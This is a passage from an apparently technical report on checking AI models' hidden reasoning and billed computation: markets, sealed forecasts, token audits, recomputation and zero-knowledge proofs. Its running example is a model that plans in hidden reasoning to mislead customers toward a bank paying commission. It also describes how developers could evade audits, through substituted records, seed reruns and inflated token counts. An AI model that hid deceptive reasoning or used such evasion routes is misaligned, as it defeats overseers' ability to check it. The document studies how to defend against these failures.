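Zhang and Wang's earlier paper, *Proof of Sampling* (2024), made the stronger claim that its protocol had only one equilibrium, in which every participant is honest. They wanted to avoid a common problem in decentralised systems, where the best strategy is to cheat some of the time. One cause is that people who expect to find no cheating stop paying for checks, which makes cheating profitable again. In their protocol, the network triggers the checks itself.

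The version for AI works as follows. A randomly chosen server answers a user's query. With probability *p*, the network chooses a second server to answer the same query. If the two outputs match, both servers receive the reward *R*. If they differ, the other servers vote on who was dishonest, and the network takes a penalty *S* from that server. Zhang and Wang find that honesty is the best strategy for everyone if

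*p* > *C*/((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*))

where *C* is the cost of running the model and *r* is the share of servers that can collude. If running the model costs 1 cent, the reward is 2 cents, the penalty is $1.98 and 10% of servers collude, the network needs to check slightly more than 1 answer in 180.

The penalty is a fixed sum, so earlier fines do not reduce it as long as the server's deposit can cover it. But the result relies on two assumptions that fit private reasoning poorly. Every server must have the model, which rules out a developer that keeps its model private, and the same input must always produce the same output.

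The formula also assumes that a cheating server gains no more than the reward for the answer. Suppose a server secretly runs a version of the model that favours one bank, and the bank pays the server $50 for each customer. Adding that gain to Zhang and Wang's calculation raises the required checking rate above 100%, so even checking every answer would not deter the server unless the penalty were larger.

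Even a perfect check of the computation would not settle a claim about what the reasoning contains. If the official model's reasoning includes a plan to hide the commission, a second server that runs the model correctly will produce the same plan, and both servers' operators will collect their rewards.

### Markets on a random review

Judging whether a record contains a plan to mislead takes skilled work, and a thorough reviewer can judge only a few records. Prediction-augmented evaluation is meant to extend a few such judgements to many items. Forecasters predict what a trusted reviewer would conclude about each item. The reviewer then judges a random selection, and the forecasts serve as estimates for the rest.

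In one illustration of the method, forecasters have a month to predict the scores a reviewer would give 100 research papers. She then scores 10 of them, chosen at random. The forecasters don't know which 10 she will score, so they have a reason to do their best on all 100. Because she scores only 10, she might spend 40 hours on each paper instead of 4.

In the running example, forecasters could predict whether a panel that spent three hours on record 48,213 would find a plan to mislead. The forecasters could be employees or AI models with access to the record, or outsiders who see only the prompt and the answer. Using outsiders would disclose the least, but they would have little evidence. They might notice that the model recommended a bank with a poor interest rate, but they couldn't see why.

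A scoring rule can reward forecasters for stating what they believe. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who gives probability *q* that the reviewer will find a plan loses (*x* − *q*)², where *x* is 1 if the reviewer finds one and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster believes the probability is *p*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². This is smallest when *q* = *p*, which means the forecaster has reported the probability they believe.

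For rare misconduct, the Brier rule gives forecasters almost no reason to be precise. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 1 in 10,000 adds an expected loss of only 0.0000008 per record. A logarithmic rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under that rule, the same mistake adds an expected loss of 0.0014, about 1,700 times as much. However, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens suffers an unlimited loss. Asking forecasters for the total number of plans in the sample would be more practical than asking about every record.

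In a market, people would trade a contract that pays $1 if the reviewer finds a plan. If no review takes place, the market cancels the trades and refunds everyone, so the price estimates the chance of a finding given that a review happens. If records are chosen for review at random, the price is also the best estimate for records that nobody reviews. But if the reviewer checks only records that users complain about, a price of 30 cents may just mean that 30% of such complaints are justified.

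Records should be drawn for review at random after trading closes, so that prices don't affect which ones are chosen. If only high-priced contracts led to a review, someone who thought a contract was slightly underpriced could push its price up to trigger the review and collect.

Refunds protect traders from losing money just because nobody reviewed the record, but they make research less profitable. Suppose a trader discovers that a contract selling for 10 cents is worth 60. The expected profit is 50 cents if the record is certain to be reviewed, but 1.5 cents if the chance of review is 3%. To keep the incentive the same, a sponsor would have to multiply the rewards by about 33.

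### An experiment in predicting a researcher

An exploratory project tested the method on claims about the industrial revolution. A researcher known for checking the accuracy of books chose ten claims from a history of the period, for example that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded an initial estimate. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

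The organisers recruited 19 people from a mailing list about forecasting and later added a group of online crowdworkers. They chose eight of the ten claims at random, and the researcher spent six hours on them. She could see the sources that forecasters had found, but she saw their predictions only after reaching her conclusions, which she did not change. She spent three more hours on each of two claims and later reassessed the others from her notes, with consistent results.

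The mailing-list group's combined forecast was about as accurate as giving a 70% probability to something that turns out to be true. The crowdworkers' forecasts and the researcher's own initial estimates were far less accurate, roughly like giving 5% to something that turns out to be true. Comparing the two groups is unfair because the crowdworkers spent less effort and didn't know whose judgement they were predicting.

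This is encouraging evidence that a small group can predict a careful reviewer, but the method did not save money. Forecasts for one question cost 20% more than asking the researcher and provided a little under three-quarters as much information per dollar. At that price, paying her to judge every claim would be cheaper, if she had the time. However, most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts. If each forecaster cost the same, two would cost about 13% as much as the researcher. The organisers caution that one of the best forecasters often went first, so other pairs might do worse.

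The experiment was also small, and reviewing eight claims out of ten is very different from reviewing 3% of a log. The researcher used the forecasters' sources, which may have brought her conclusions closer to theirs. Most importantly, outsiders can't look up hidden reasoning the way the forecasters could look up the history.

AI forecasters could make predictions about a million records affordable. A 2026 analysis in the magazine Asterisk, written by someone who runs an AI forecasting company, reports that the company's system beat most human traders in a play-money market in 2024, using models that are now obsolete. But an AI that reads a record and predicts the reviewer's verdict does much the same job as the grader in a two-stage audit. A market is worth the extra effort mainly when some traders have information that the grader lacks.

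### Thin trading, insiders and disputed verdicts

Prediction markets need traders, and few people may want to trade on AI reasoning. According to an article in Asterisk, about 90% of trading on Kalshi, a large prediction market, is on sports. Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have dozens of markets about AI, with $25 million in trading, but the writer considers them too poor to inform decisions. In some, traders bet on which AI model will be best in a given week, and a popularity vote decides the result.

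Traders may put very little money on useful questions. Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID-19 averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, which they then did. Asterisk's analysis found that heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets lasting at least 90 days, so it might not make a monthly market on reasoning records more accurate.

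A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. Suppose a sponsor funds an automated market, in which a program always offers to trade and sets prices with a standard formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If the sponsor limits its loss to $8,000, a developer could push the estimated chance that its claim is false from 40% to 5% by spending $24,000. The developer would make a profit if a review later upheld the claim. Informed traders could push the price back, but a market this small might not have any.

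The people with the best information work for the developer. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* proposes subsidising markets about events inside AI companies, partly to draw out what insiders know. It acknowledges that this could leak dangerous information, change how staff behave and make insiders richer. Employers also have reasons to forbid their staff from trading on these markets. Asterisk notes that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets.

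Insiders may also be able to change the outcome. An employee who bet that the auditor would find many plans to mislead could write prompts that provoke such plans. A company could instead run an internal market, as Google has done for other questions, and publish only the price. Outsiders would then have to trust the company's account of who traded.

Every wager or market also needs a resolver, the person or procedure that decides who won. A line such as "Keep the focus on the welcome bonus" could be a plan to mislead or ordinary marketing, and with millions of dollars at stake, both sides would hire lawyers. The parties should agree on a rubric, a panel and a rule for split decisions before the draw, and panel members should have no money on the result. Even then, forecasters earn money by predicting the panel's verdict, so if the panel overlooks a kind of deception, forecasters profit by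 overlooking it too.

### Sealed forecasts

A sealed forecast tests the results of private reasoning without revealing it. The developer asks its model a question that events will settle, such as whether a certain bank will cut its savings rate by the end of March. The model reasons in private and gives a probability. The developer publishes a salted hash of the question and the forecast, then reveals both in April so anyone can check the hash and score the forecast.

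Luck rarely produces a long series of accurate forecasts. On 100 independent questions with even odds, someone who guesses will get 70 or more right about once in 25,000 attempts. But the score measures forecasting skill, which a dishonest model can also have. The model in the savings-account example could predict interest rates perfectly and still recommend the bank that pays a commission.

Comparing the model's private forecasts with its public advice would be more revealing. Suppose the developer seals the model's forecast of which account will pay each customer the most over the next year, and a third party keeps a record of the advice each customer received. If the forecasts often favour one bank and the advice another, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the model gave its advice despite predicting that another account would pay more. A developer that expected the comparison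 could train the model to make the two agree, so this test is more likely to expose careless developers than determined ones.

Anthropic already publishes hashes of conclusions before revealing them, though these concern software flaws rather than future events. Its Claude models search for the flaws, and by November 2, 2026, its public ledger contained 7,349 hashes, each covering the details of a vulnerability that the company had reported or planned to report to the software's maintainers. Anthropic reveals the details when the disclosure period ends, and readers can then check them against the hash. The hashes do not cover the model's chain of thought.

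Examiners can also seal their answers, as they did in a mathematics challenge. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, published ten research questions and encrypted their own answers for a short time so that nobody could copy them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all ten. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company believed six were very likely correct, but Scientific American reported that mathematicians had already found possible gaps in at least one of them. OpenAI later lowered its count to at least five, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. If experts need time to agree on a proof, they will probably find it harder to agree on whether a passage is deceptive.

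The challenge also showed that a correct answer is weak evidence of whose reasoning produced it. Its rules excluded human mathematical help, but the organisers did not enforce them in this round, and OpenAI's models had worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians. For a second batch of problems, the organisers tested and graded four AI systems themselves. A developer's sealed forecasts raise the same doubt about whose reasoning was used, because a human expert could have written them.

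### Opening only the successes

A developer can make a poor forecaster look skilled by revealing only its best forecasts. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A developer could seal every set by publishing its hash, and all the hashes together would take up only 32 kilobytes. Once the results were known, the developer could open the one set that is entirely correct.

A developer can also make a model's record look better by leaving failures out of an ordinary series of predictions. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 predictions and half are wrong. Its average Brier loss is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. If the developer reveals only the 50 correct predictions, the loss appears to be 0.01.

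Outsiders can prevent this by choosing the questions, accepting one numbered commitment for each, and setting a date by which the developer must open all of them. Any forecast that stays sealed should receive the worst possible score, which is 1 under the Brier rule. The average in the example would then rise to 0.505, so the developer would get a better score by revealing its mistakes.

Anthropic's ledger has one useful safeguard of this kind, because a withdrawn entry keeps its place and hash. But the ledger records only selected findings. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by the same date, about five times the number of hashes. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them, but the rate may differ for the rest. The commitment dates also come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published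 the hash. Proving when a hash appeared requires an independent copy of the ledger.

In the Ramanujan Machine (2026) mathematics challenge, the organisers keep a public list of entrants' hashes and the time they received each one. They plan to report which submissions they accepted in full or in part and which AI tools the entrants used. An entrant can still decline to reveal a bad answer, but can't remove its hash from the list.

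## Fingerprints, recomputation and token counts

A published hash doesn't reveal which model wrote a chain of thought, so the tamer model's 390 records in the savings-account example would all match the published root. To check which model wrote them, an outsider needs evidence about the computation. A customer with no access to the model's internals can check little more than the number of hidden tokens on the bill. A checker who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can repeat the run.

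### Estimating the hidden tokens on a bill

Customers have a financial reason to check the token counts they are billed for. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a single test of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Hidden reasoning made up more than 60% of that cost, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Overstating the hidden tokens by 30% would therefore have added more than $12,000 to the bill.

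Wang and colleagues built PALACE, which estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer alone. A small language model learns to make this estimate from examples that the provider releases, each with a prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. A second program sorts new prompts by subject, such as mathematics or medicine, and loads a version of the estimator tuned to that subject. The auditor compares the estimate with the length billed.

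The estimates are rough. Wang and colleagues count one as correct if it is within 33% of the true figure. One version of PALACE met that standard for 88% of general questions, but for only 58% to 64% of questions about coding, medicine and mathematics. Errors partly cancel over many requests, and the same version's totals for whole sets of questions were off by about 5% to 17%. A customer could use these totals to catch a provider that doubled its counts, but not one that added 5%.

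A provider can also raise the bill without miscounting tokens, by secretly making the model write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, test for this by sending each question twice, the second time with an added prompt that encourages a longer answer. If the provider has already lengthened its answers, the added prompt lengthens them much less than usual. The test had an average detection rate of 85.1% on four open models, with false positives below 2%, and flagged 7 of 15 live services.

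Outsiders can run this test without the provider's help, but it covers only visible answers. A flag doesn't prove dishonesty, because undisclosed instructions that a provider added to improve its answers also count as padding.

### Counting tokens with a hash tree

CoIn requires more evidence from the provider. The provider splits the hidden reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It uses a program chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. It joins each token's embedding to that of its block, hashes each result, and puts the hashes in a Merkle tree. A provider that bills for 5,000 hidden tokens must have 5,000 leaves in the tree.

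The auditor starts with 30% of the blocks, opens a tenth of the tokens in each, and checks their paths to the root. The provider could have filled the tree with junk, so two small neural networks also score whether the opened tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. If the scores are too low, the auditor opens more blocks, one at a time, until the evidence passes. If the auditor runs out of blocks first, CoIn flags the provider.

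Sun and colleagues report average detection rates of up to 94.7% when the provider had added three invented tokens for every genuine one, but only about 40% when it had forged 10% of the tokens. Honest providers can also fail, because the network that compares blocks with answers misjudged about 12% of genuine samples, partly because real reasoning contains passages that contribute nothing to the answer. A provider that CoIn wrongly flags has to show the original text to clear itself.

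CoIn also reveals some of the reasoning even when it works properly. With 256-token blocks, audits of honest providers exposed an average of 38% of the blocks as embeddings. When Sun and colleagues had a language model try to reconstruct hidden text from what an auditor would see, it recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. Hiding only the wording would poorly protect someone who had asked a medical question.

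### A plausible count can be false

Passing either audit doesn't prove that the model generated the tokens. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy gap in *Token Inflation*. CoIn checks whether text is relevant to the answer, but relevant text may be repeated or come from another model. PALACE checks whether the bill agrees with an estimate, but the provider writes the answer the estimate depends on and supplies the examples that train the estimator. The provider can also try either audit in private and submit only what passes.

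In the worst case that Hoque and colleagues tested against CoIn, a provider could overstate its token count by an average of 1,469%, turning an honest $100 bill into one of about $1,569. Manipulation raised PALACE's estimates by as much as 247% on average. Even when customers could read the full reasoning, a third audit missed over-reporting of about 51%, partly because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way.

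The gap matters for provenance as well as billing. The tamer model's 390 chains of thought have ordinary lengths and are relevant to the answers, so CoIn and PALACE would probably pass nearly all of them.

An auditor can make cheating harder by choosing CoIn's scoring network only after the provider has committed to the text, much as an auditor using sampling draws the seed only after the developer publishes the root. This reduced the share of invented blocks that passed from 73% to at most 28%. The provider can still get away with the blocks that pass, and Hoque and colleagues conclude that closing this gap requires evidence the provider doesn't control, such as attested hardware, a cryptographic proof, or a third party repeating the computation.

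### Why identical runs differ

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can differ slightly on real hardware. An outsider who checked a run by repeating it and comparing the texts would therefore falsely accuse some honest developers.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor divides long sums among many parallel units, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software and the other requests the processor is handling.

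These differences are tiny until the software picks the next token. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE* that a small numerical error can change which token is picked, and the rest of the text may then differ.

The checker can avoid this by feeding the recorded text through the model instead of having the model generate new text. At each position, the checker tests whether the recorded token fits the model's scores, allowing for small numerical differences. This is also faster than the original run, because a model can process existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time. TOPLOC, a method for checking models whose weights are public, uses this shortcut.

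### Repeating the run with the weights

*DiFR* (2025) treats the comparison as a hypothesis test. The provider specifies the weights, the numerical precision, the settings for choosing tokens and the random seed. The verifier runs each recorded prompt and output through the model under that specification and computes a statistic that measures the discrepancies. The two hypotheses are that the discrepancies come only from acceptable numerical noise, or that the provider departed from the specification, such as by using another model or a lower precision.

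The tolerance is a threshold on that statistic. The checker will miss a close substitute if the tolerance is too loose and fail honest providers if it is too tight. The checker should therefore set the tolerance using honest runs on the types of chip the developer uses.

TOPLOC fingerprints a model's internal values with locality-sensitive hashing, in which similar inputs give similar results. This lets the checker accept a close match, whereas with an ordinary hash, one rounding error would change the fingerprint completely.

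*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes SVIP, which trains an additional task whose correct result depends on a secret. A trusted intermediary gives the secrets to users. A provider that runs a different model should get the task wrong, and the user can check this without repeating the run. But each model needs its own training, and the intermediary has to keep changing the secrets because a provider could pose as a user to work them out.

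The seed is important when the substitute is closely related to the named model. A checker who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers used to choose each token, so there is usually only one correct token at each step. Without the seed, the checker can only judge whether each token was reasonably likely, and a tamer version of the same model would produce many tokens that are also likely under the original.

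A developer that chooses its own seeds can still cheat. If it wants to hide a chain of thought, it could rerun the named model with new seeds until the model writes an innocent one that ends in the same answer. It could then file that record, and every token would pass because the named model did write the text, though not in the run that produced the user's answer. This would be hard for a long answer, which has to match word for word, but easy for one that only names a savings account. To prevent such reruns from passing, the developer could derive each seed from the request's number and a random value from the user's program, so that only one run is valid.

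Recomputation takes little computing if the checker reruns only a random sample of records. A sample of 7,700 from the month's 1,000,000 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 390 substitutes. Those 7,700 records contain about 15 million tokens of reasoning, less than 1% of the month's total.

Access is a much greater obstacle. The weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and the prompts contain users' private information. Even the METR team inside Anthropic usually doesn't learn the architecture of the company's models. A developer might be more willing to let a checker repeat runs on its premises, using machines with no outside connection.

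### Two servers and a referee

Refereed delegation, the method behind the Verde system, needs only one honest party among several. In the simplest version, two servers run the same computation. If their results agree, the user accepts them. If not, a referee identifies the dishonest server without repeating the whole run.

Each server commits to the intermediate states of its computation, and the referee compares the two states at the halfway point. If they match, the servers diverged in the second half. Otherwise, they diverged in the first. The referee keeps halving that part until one step remains, then recomputes only that step. For a run of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. Anchuri and colleagues note that systems for speeding up the Ethereum blockchain already settle disputes this way.

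Rounding might also give two honest servers with different chips different results after the first few additions, and the referee would then blame one of them for a harmless difference. The servers can avoid this by performing every operation in a fixed order, which usually makes them slower. They could also agree on a tolerance, but a dishonest server might then build up a large error from many small ones.

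For private reasoning, the developer would also have to find someone to run the second server. That party would need the weights, the prompt and the reasoning, and would have to be unwilling to collude. A cloud company that already hosts the developer's models might be suitable, although it would have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

### Disguised requests and committed scores

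IMMACULATE is designed to let the provider keep its weights private. The provider first publishes a commitment to a high-precision reference version of its model. For each request it answers, it saves the logits behind each choice of token and sends the user a commitment to them. An auditor submits requests that look like any other customer's. Once an answer arrives, the auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof.

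The provider then runs the reference model on the same request, but forces it to choose the same tokens as the original run so that the two runs can't diverge. The provider has to prove that its saved logits lead to those tokens, that the answer and the token count follow from the tokens, and that it has correctly calculated how far the saved logits are from the reference model's. The auditor receives the distribution of these distances.

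Guo and colleagues use several measures, including total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the original run gave two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reference model gives them 55% and 45%, the distance is 0.05. With Llama 3 70B running normally, the distance was above 0.1 for only 0.017% of tokens. The share rose to 1.7% when the provider cut the precision from 16 bits to 8, and to 11% when it substituted a model with 8 billion parameters.

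A single request gives weaker evidence. With thresholds meant to flag no more than 1 in 100,000 honest requests, the test caught 42% to 99% of requests answered by a smaller model, but only 1% to 10% of those answered by the right model at reduced precision. The 1-in-100,000 rate is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only a few thousand requests and none of the honest ones failed.

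The auditor therefore needs to check many requests. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those cases, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once.

Saving and committing to the logits slowed the service by 1% or less. Guo and colleagues estimate the storage at about 1 KB per token, or about 2 terabytes a month in the running example. An audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one. That extra time is negligible for a service that handles billions of requests, but for a developer with 1,000,000 runs a month, 3,000 audits would take as much processing time as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary runs, although on general-purpose processors instead of graphics chips.

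The prototype runs the reference model in a trusted execution environment made by Intel, although the paper's abstract describes the method as working without trusted hardware. The prototype does not need special graphics chips, but an outsider still has to trust a chip manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted execution environment, but it would require much more computation. Guo and colleagues did not test token over-reporting, but they argue mathematically that it is a special case of model substitution.

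IMMACULATE is also meant to catch providers that cheat to save or make money, which is not the motive in the savings-account example. It excludes cheating that increases computing costs. The developer in the example has to pay to run the tamer model as well as the named one, but 390 extra runs cost almost nothing. Moreover, an auditor who writes the requests would see a substitution only if one of them led the model to plan to mislead. Choosing records from the log with a challenge seed would be better, though it would require the developer to keep every record's logits until the draw.

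### Opening one path through the network

In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to check the internal values of a run. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and the value of each neuron depends on the values in the layer before it:

*a_j* = *φ*(Σ *w_ij* *a_i*)

Here *a_j* is the value of neuron *j*, the *a_i* are the values of the neurons that feed into it, the *w_ij* are the weights on those connections, and *φ* is a fixed function.

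The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights in advance. After a run, it puts all the neurons' values in a Merkle tree and sends the root with the answer. The verifier then sends a random challenge that picks one neuron in the output layer, one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input. For each neuron on this path, the provider opens its value, the values that feed into it and the weights on those connections. The verifier checks the openings and recalculates each neuron's value.

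Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking neurons at random places in the network. They found in experiments that two models often differ noticeably only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass even if the answer came from the wrong model. A full path always includes late layers, and it ends at the input, which the provider can't change.

Anchuri and colleagues tested the idea on two versions of Llama-2-7B, one of them further trained for conversation. Their weights differed by only about 5%. Across 25 pieces of text, the average gap between the two models' internal values grew from 0.013 in the earliest block of layers to 0.267 in the last. Attempts to forge internal values for the model failed in about 3.5 million path checks. But a gap of 0.013 is small, and a practical check has to tolerate some rounding error. They leave models that run at reduced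 precision, where rounding errors are larger, for future work.

The method is much faster than a full cryptographic proof. Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM, which produces a zero-knowledge proof of the entire run, took 388.3 seconds, or about 67,000 times as long. Verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The openings are larger than zkLLM's proof, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, but this is a small drawback given the time saved.

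The provider gains this speed by giving up cryptographic soundness. A full proof covers every step of the run, whereas the path check relies on an assumption, called trace separation, that if two models give clearly different outputs, their internal values are also far apart. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the chance of missing a substitute model is at most the chance that this assumption fails plus the chance that the path misses the difference. The evidence that both chances are small comes from experiments on a few models.

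The guarantee also applies only to a provider that runs another model and commits to the values that model produced. A provider that invents values could confine its changes to a single neuron. In a layer of *N* neurons, a random path finds that neuron with probability 1/*N*. If *N* is 4,096, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. At 3.4 MB per path, the openings would total about 42 GB. Making the method secure against every kind of forgery in language models remains an open problem. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that weaker checks may be enough when a provider answers a great many queries or would forfeit a bond if caught.

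Storage would make old records hard to check. The test committed to 192 tables of values, each with 64 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 100 MB in total at two bytes per number. If each row represents one token, a 2,000-token chain of thought would produce about 3 GB, and a month's 1,000,000 records about 3 petabytes. The developer couldn't safely discard the values and recompute them later, because rounding differences would change the hashes. The verifier would therefore have to send its challenge soon after each run.

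### Who sees the weights, prompts and reasoning

A developer may reject a check because of what it reveals, even if the check is accurate and uses few resources. The table shows who besides the provider needs to see each kind of information.

| Method | Weights | Prompt | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALACE | Nobody | Auditor | Nobody, for the audited request; the provider releases other examples for training |
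| CoIn | Nobody | Auditor | Auditor, as embeddings of some blocks and tokens |
| SVIP | Whoever trains the additional task | User | Nobody |
| DiFR and TOPLOC | Checker | Checker | Checker |
| Refereed delegation | Second server; referee for the disputed step | Second server | Second server |
| IMMACULATE | Nobody | Auditor, who wrote it | Nobody |
| Path opening | Verifier, along the path | Verifier | Verifier, when it is part of the input |

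When a reasoning model writes its answer, its input includes the chain of thought it has already written, so a verifier who follows a path back to the input needs that text. Each audit also reveals more of the weights. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding both the weights and the internal values by giving a zero-knowledge proof of the path alone, which they expect to take far less computation than proving the whole run.

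A developer that wants to answer doubts about its records now would probably do best to have one trusted checker repeat a random sample of runs on the developer's premises.

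## Zero-knowledge proofs of hidden reasoning

Repeating a run requires a checker who can see the weights, the prompt and the reasoning. A zero-knowledge proof makes that checker unnecessary. After the run, the developer computes the proof, a file that anyone with an ordinary computer can use to confirm that the committed model gave the answer. The file doesn't reveal the weights or the chain of thought. But producing it takes a lot of computation, and a valid proof doesn't show whether the reasoning was honest.

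### What the developer proves

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives a detailed version of the claim for models with hidden reasoning. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing tokens. For each answer, it then proves that it holds a run of that model that begins with the user's request, includes the hidden prompt and chain of thought, and ends in the answer the user received. Song's version allows errors up to published limits.

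Such a proof supports the provenance claim. In the savings-account example, the tamer model's 390 chains of thought would fail verification because the named model's weights would not have produced those tokens. The proof also contains a commitment to the hidden tokens, so an auditor who later opens the record can check that its text matches them. The public statement includes the number of reasoning tokens on the customer's bill, which PALACE can only estimate.

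The developer does not prove which machine did the work, or when. It could compute the run after answering, but this would take at least as much computation as running the model honestly.

### A matrix multiplication as an equation

Most of a model's work consists of matrix multiplications. At each layer, a list of numbers represents each token, and the model multiplies these lists by a matrix of weights. If *A* holds the tokens' numbers and *B* holds the weights, each entry of the result *C* is

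*C_ij* = Σ *A_ik* *B_kj*

where the sum runs over *k*. Proof systems need exact arithmetic, so the developer scales and rounds the numbers to integers. For example, 0.37 might become 37.

The calculation then takes place in a finite field. In the simplest kind, the numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, and results wrap around at *p*. If *p* is 101, 60 + 50 equals 9. Finite fields are useful because two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so a verifier who compares them at a random point in a large field will almost certainly notice the difference.

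The prime must be larger than any number in the real calculation. Otherwise, a false result could satisfy the equation by wrapping around. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. Adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can already give about 540 million, so the proof must include limits on the size of each number.

### A random check on a 2×2 example

Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The developer claims that their product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier wants to check this claim with *p* = 101 without repeating the multiplication.

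The four entries of *C* define a polynomial:

*C*(*x*, *y*) = 19(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) + 22(1 − *x*)*y* + 43*x*(1 − *y*) + 50*xy*

When *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, this gives the four entries. It also has a value at every other point. *A* and *B* define polynomials in the same way, and *C* is the correct product only if

*C*(*x*, *y*) = *A*(*x*, 0)*B*(0, *y*) + *A*(*x*, 1)*B*(1, *y*)

for every *x* and *y*. The verifier picks *x* = 3 and *y* = 5 at random. The left side is 152 − 220 − 516 + 750 = 166, which wraps around to 65. On the right, *A*(3, 0) = 7, *B*(0, 5) = 10, *A*(3, 1) = 8 and *B*(1, 5) = 12, so the sum is 70 + 96 = 166, which also gives 65.

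If the developer had claimed 51 instead of 50, the left side would have been 181, or 80 after wrapping around. The verifier would miss this error only if *x* or *y* were 0, which is true of about 2% of possible pairs.

The verifier still has to add up the terms on the right, which is slow for large matrices. A sumcheck transfers this work to the developer. The developer sends a polynomial *g*(*t*) and claims that it equals *A*(3, *t*)*B*(*t*, 5). In this case, the correct polynomial is

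*g*(*t*) = (7 + *t*)(10 + 2*t*) = 70 + 24*t* + 2*t*²

The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) equals 65, then picks another random number, such as *t* = 4. Here *g*(4) = 198, or 97 after wrapping around. The developer must show that *A*(3, 4) = 11 and *B*(4, 5) = 18, whose product is also 198. To defend the false value of 80, the developer would have to send a different quadratic, which could match the correct one at no more than two of the 101 possible values of *t*.

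The saving is large for real models. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications. Each entry of the product is a sum of 4,096 terms. Because 4,096 is 2¹², a sumcheck reduces that sum to a single term in 12 rounds, and the verifier checks one quadratic in each round. Solberg draws the random numbers from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so the chance that a false claim passes is negligible.

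### From one multiplication to a whole answer

In the example, the verifier is left with one claim about *A* and another about *B*. *B* contains weights, so the developer proves the claim about it against the published commitment to the model. *A* came from the previous layer, so the claim about it becomes the one to check there. The proof works backwards this way until it reaches the input.

Some steps in a model, such as turning scores into probabilities, are not multiplications. Most systems replace these steps with a table of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that each pair used appears in the table.

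The developer can generate each of the verifier's random numbers by hashing everything the proof contains so far, a method known as Fiat–Shamir. The verifier then does not have to be online, and the result is a single file that anyone can check later. However, a dishonest developer can change a salt and try again until it gets favorable numbers.

The proof described so far is not zero-knowledge. The 18 in the example is a combination of the weights, and every further proof would reveal another. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs from Sable would reveal a model's weights. A developer that published such a proof for each of the 1,000,000 monthly answers in the running example would reveal its model's weights within 14 hours. A zero-knowledge system adds random masks, so the revealed values look random but the equations can still be checked.

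### The cost of proofs since 2024

zkLLM, published in 2024, was an early zero-knowledge system for models with billions of parameters. Song reports that it took 803 seconds to prove a run of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on an A100, a data-centre chip. The next year, Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, presented a system that took about 22 seconds, but for GPT-2, a far smaller model. As late as February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models.

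That description seems outdated since Anthropic released FlashProve later in 2026. Solberg reports that FlashProve proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 401 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100 chip, it handles about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 passages, each 1,024 tokens long. That averages about nine seconds per passage, including the work of making the proofs zero-knowledge.

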